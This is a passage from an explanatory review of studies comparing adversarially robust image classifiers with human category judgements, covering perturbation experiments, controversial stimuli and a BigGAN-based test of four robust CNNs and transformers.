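*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used images computed from adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, which neither of the previous two studies did, and found a far larger effect on people. Its 119 participants saw pictures for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories. With the strongest of the main perturbations, about 90% of answers no longer named the original category, while perturbations of the same size from an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect. When the perturbation was aimed at a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

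The limit in this experiment applied to the whole perturbation, with $\|\delta\|_2\le30$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Spread over the 150,528 values of the picture, the typical change is

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}}\approx0.077,$$

or about 20 of the 255 brightness steps. Such a perturbation is about five times as large as the largest one allowed by a limit of 4/255 per value. Random changes of this size do not disturb people's judgement, but a computed change can draw parts of another animal. Somebody who answers "cat" when a picture of a dog has acquired cat-like features may be describing the new picture correctly.

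The experiment is therefore better evidence that robust networks use features people recognise than that people are easy to fool. However, it took a perturbation about twice as large to reduce people's accuracy as much as that of a second robust ResNet-50. Perturbations were also much less effective at steering people's answers when they were made with networks whose adversarial training limited the change to each pixel instead of the size of the whole perturbation.

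### Controversial stimuli

A person and a network can respond to the same cat-like features but need different amounts of them before they answer "cat". Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, developed a way to look for such differences. A controversial stimulus is an image to which two models give clearly different answers. If a person names one object, at least one of the models must disagree with that person. To find an image that model A classifies as a cat and model B as a horse, a program can maximise

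$$\min\{p_A(\text{cat}),\,p_B(\text{horse})\},$$

which is high only if both models are confident.

Golan and colleagues started from random noise and altered the pixels until two models disagreed. When both models were ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10, the resulting images did not look like any of the ten classes to people. Sixty people then rated how likely each class was to be present in images made this way and in some ordinary photographs. A hybrid model, trained both to classify images and to estimate how probable they are, predicted the ratings best. Two adversarially trained CNNs came next, ahead of the ordinary networks. For the photographs alone, however, an ordinary VGG-16 predicted the ratings best, and no model predicted an individual's ratings as well as the average of the other participants' ratings did.

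### Pictures made to divide four robust classifiers

Many of the images in that experiment were unrecognisable, and a classifier's answer to a meaningless pattern says little about where it separates lions from race cars. Reznik and colleagues therefore searched only among pictures from BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet. BigGAN turns a list of random numbers and a mixture of classes into a picture. An evolutionary program varied the numbers and the mixture to minimise

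$$-\ln f(A\mid x)-\ln g(B\mid x),$$

where *f* and *g* are the probabilities that two classifiers give to their assigned classes, *A* and *B*, for the picture *x*. If both probabilities are 0.9, the sum is 0.21. If one is 0.99 and the other only 0.1, it is 2.31, so the program could not succeed by convincing just one classifier.

The classifiers were ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B/16 and Swin-L, all with adversarial training. The eight classes included "lion", "golden retriever", "race car" and "container ship". The team kept three pictures for each of the six pairs of classifiers and each of the 56 ordered pairs of classes, or 1,008 in all. Sixty people judged 168 pictures each, with no time limit, so each picture was judged by ten people. For each picture, they chose between the two assigned classes and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

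The table shows how often each classifier matched people's judgments on images designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The last column gives a score that also takes confidence into account.

| Classifier | Type | Matches with people | Confidence-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | CNN | 51.3% | 0.102 |
| ConvNeXt-L | CNN | 50.8% | 0.148 |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 49.3% | 0.074 |
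| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 48.6% | 0.021 |

The majority answer of the other nine people matched a person's choice in 85.0% to 86.8% of trials.

### Why the matches average 50%

The percentages in the table look like guessing, but their average follows from the design. The two classifiers give opposite answers to every picture, and a person must choose one of those answers, so each choice matches exactly one classifier. Let $a_{AB}$ be the share of choices that match classifier *A* on pictures made to divide *A* and *B*. Then $a_{AB}+a_{BA}=1$. Each of the four classifiers has three opponents, so the average over all of them is

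$$\frac14\sum_A\frac13\sum_{B\ne A}a_{AB}=\frac{1}{12}\times6=\frac12,$$

because each of the six pairs contributes 1 to the sum. The four figures in the table do average 50.0%.

On pictures where two networks disagree, excellent classifiers would match people at the same average rate as poor ones. Suppose two networks each match people on 99% of a large collection of pictures and make their mistakes on different pictures. Each matches people on half of the pictures where they disagree. A figure near 50% therefore does not measure how far a classifier is from human judgement in general.

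The experiment could have shown that one classifier matched people's choices much better than the others. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's preferences, with as much variation as real people showed. That classifier matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the simulated choices, and the other three would have averaged about 38%. In the real experiment, no classifier stood out, and people did not side with one classifier significantly more often than the other in any pair.

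People agreed with one another more often than the roughly 50% expected if they had found the pictures meaningless and guessed. Agreement was even higher when people said they were certain, with the majority of the other participants matching 92.6% to 93.5% of those answers. So these pictures often had a fairly clear answer for people, and neither classifier in a pair reliably gave it.

### Seventeen networks that did not shape the pictures

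A stronger test used 17 other robust classifiers from RobustBench. These had not been used to make or select the pictures, so the design allowed all 17 to match people on every clear picture. On average, they matched an individual's choice in 67.3% of trials, and the best reached 73.2%. Two people matched each other in 81.3%. Guessing gives 50%, so the average network was about 55% of the way from guessing to the level of agreement between two people.

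The comparison with individuals is fairly generous to the networks. If 90% of people choose "lion" for a picture, two people will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a network that always gives the majority answer will agree with 90% of people. A network that had learned the typical human answer could therefore have beaten 81.3%. The majority answer among the other nine participants matched 85.9% of individual choices.

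The selection of the pictures may still have put the networks at a disadvantage. Several of the 17 have designs similar to the four used in the search, and all were trained for the same kind of robustness, so a picture on which two of the original classifiers disagree is probably harder than average for the others too. Pairs of the 17 agreed only 67.2% of the time. A search for pictures on which two particular people disagree would have lowered the human figure as well, but nobody did one. The gap of 14 percentage points would probably be smaller for an unselected set of pictures.

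Among the 17 networks, Reznik and colleagues found no significant correlation between a network's agreement with people and its size, clean accuracy or robust accuracy. Seventeen networks are too few to rule out a modest relationship. But if robustness were enough to produce human-like categories, the most robust networks should have come much closer to the human level than they did.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

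There is some evidence that the CNNs were closer to people than the transformers. On the pictures made to divide them, the differences in simple matches were too small to mean anything. The confidence-weighted score, called signed-rank cosine similarity, gives a slightly different result. It ranks a person's answers by confidence and a network's answers by the gap between the two logits, then gives each rank a sign for the category chosen:

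$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_k r_k^{\text{person}}\,r_k^{\text{network}}}{1^2+2^2+\dots+n^2}$$

With three pictures, a person's signed ranks might be 3, −2 and 1, and the network's 3, 2 and −1. They agree on only one picture, but both are most confident about that one, so the score is positive, at (9 − 4 − 1)/14, or about 0.29. Both CNNs scored significantly above zero and neither transformer did, but no CNN differed significantly from a transformer in a direct comparison.

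The difference was clearer on pictures designed to make the other classifiers disagree. The four networks matched people in 64.6% to 72.0% of these trials, and both CNNs had higher confidence-weighted scores than both transformers. But each network had a different set of pictures. Those for ResNet-101 came from pairs among one CNN and two transformers, while those for Swin-L came from pairs among two CNNs and one transformer. If pictures from some pairs were harder, that could explain part of the difference. ResNet-101 also had a different training schedule from the other three, so the experiment does not establish that convolution caused the CNNs' advantage.

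### From generated pictures to ordinary photographs

The experiment cannot show how often robust classifiers and people disagree about ordinary photographs. Each search examined up to 11,000 candidate images (22 in each of 500 rounds), and the team kept the three most divisive results from at least eight searches. The chosen images were also blends of two classes, unlike most photographs. The same four classifiers label most real ImageNet photographs correctly and must rarely confuse a lion with a race car.

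The generated pictures on which attack-resistant networks disagree test how a classifier handles images that differ from its training photographs. Adversarial training does not determine where one category should end and another begin once an image differs from all of those photographs by more than a small limit. People classified many of the generated pictures consistently, so the disagreement is not limited to pictures without a right answer.

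As with the mixtures of duck and rabbit, people and networks had to choose between two names and could not reject both, so it is somewhat unclear what their agreement means.

All 21 classifiers were adversarially trained with a limit on how much each pixel could change. Gaziv and colleagues had found that networks trained this way were less effective at steering people's answers than networks trained with a limit on the total size of the perturbation. Networks with the total limit might therefore agree with people more often on these pictures. Reznik and colleagues' results show that robust networks fall short of human agreement, but they tested no classifiers without adversarial training, so the results don't show whether it narrowed or widened the gap.
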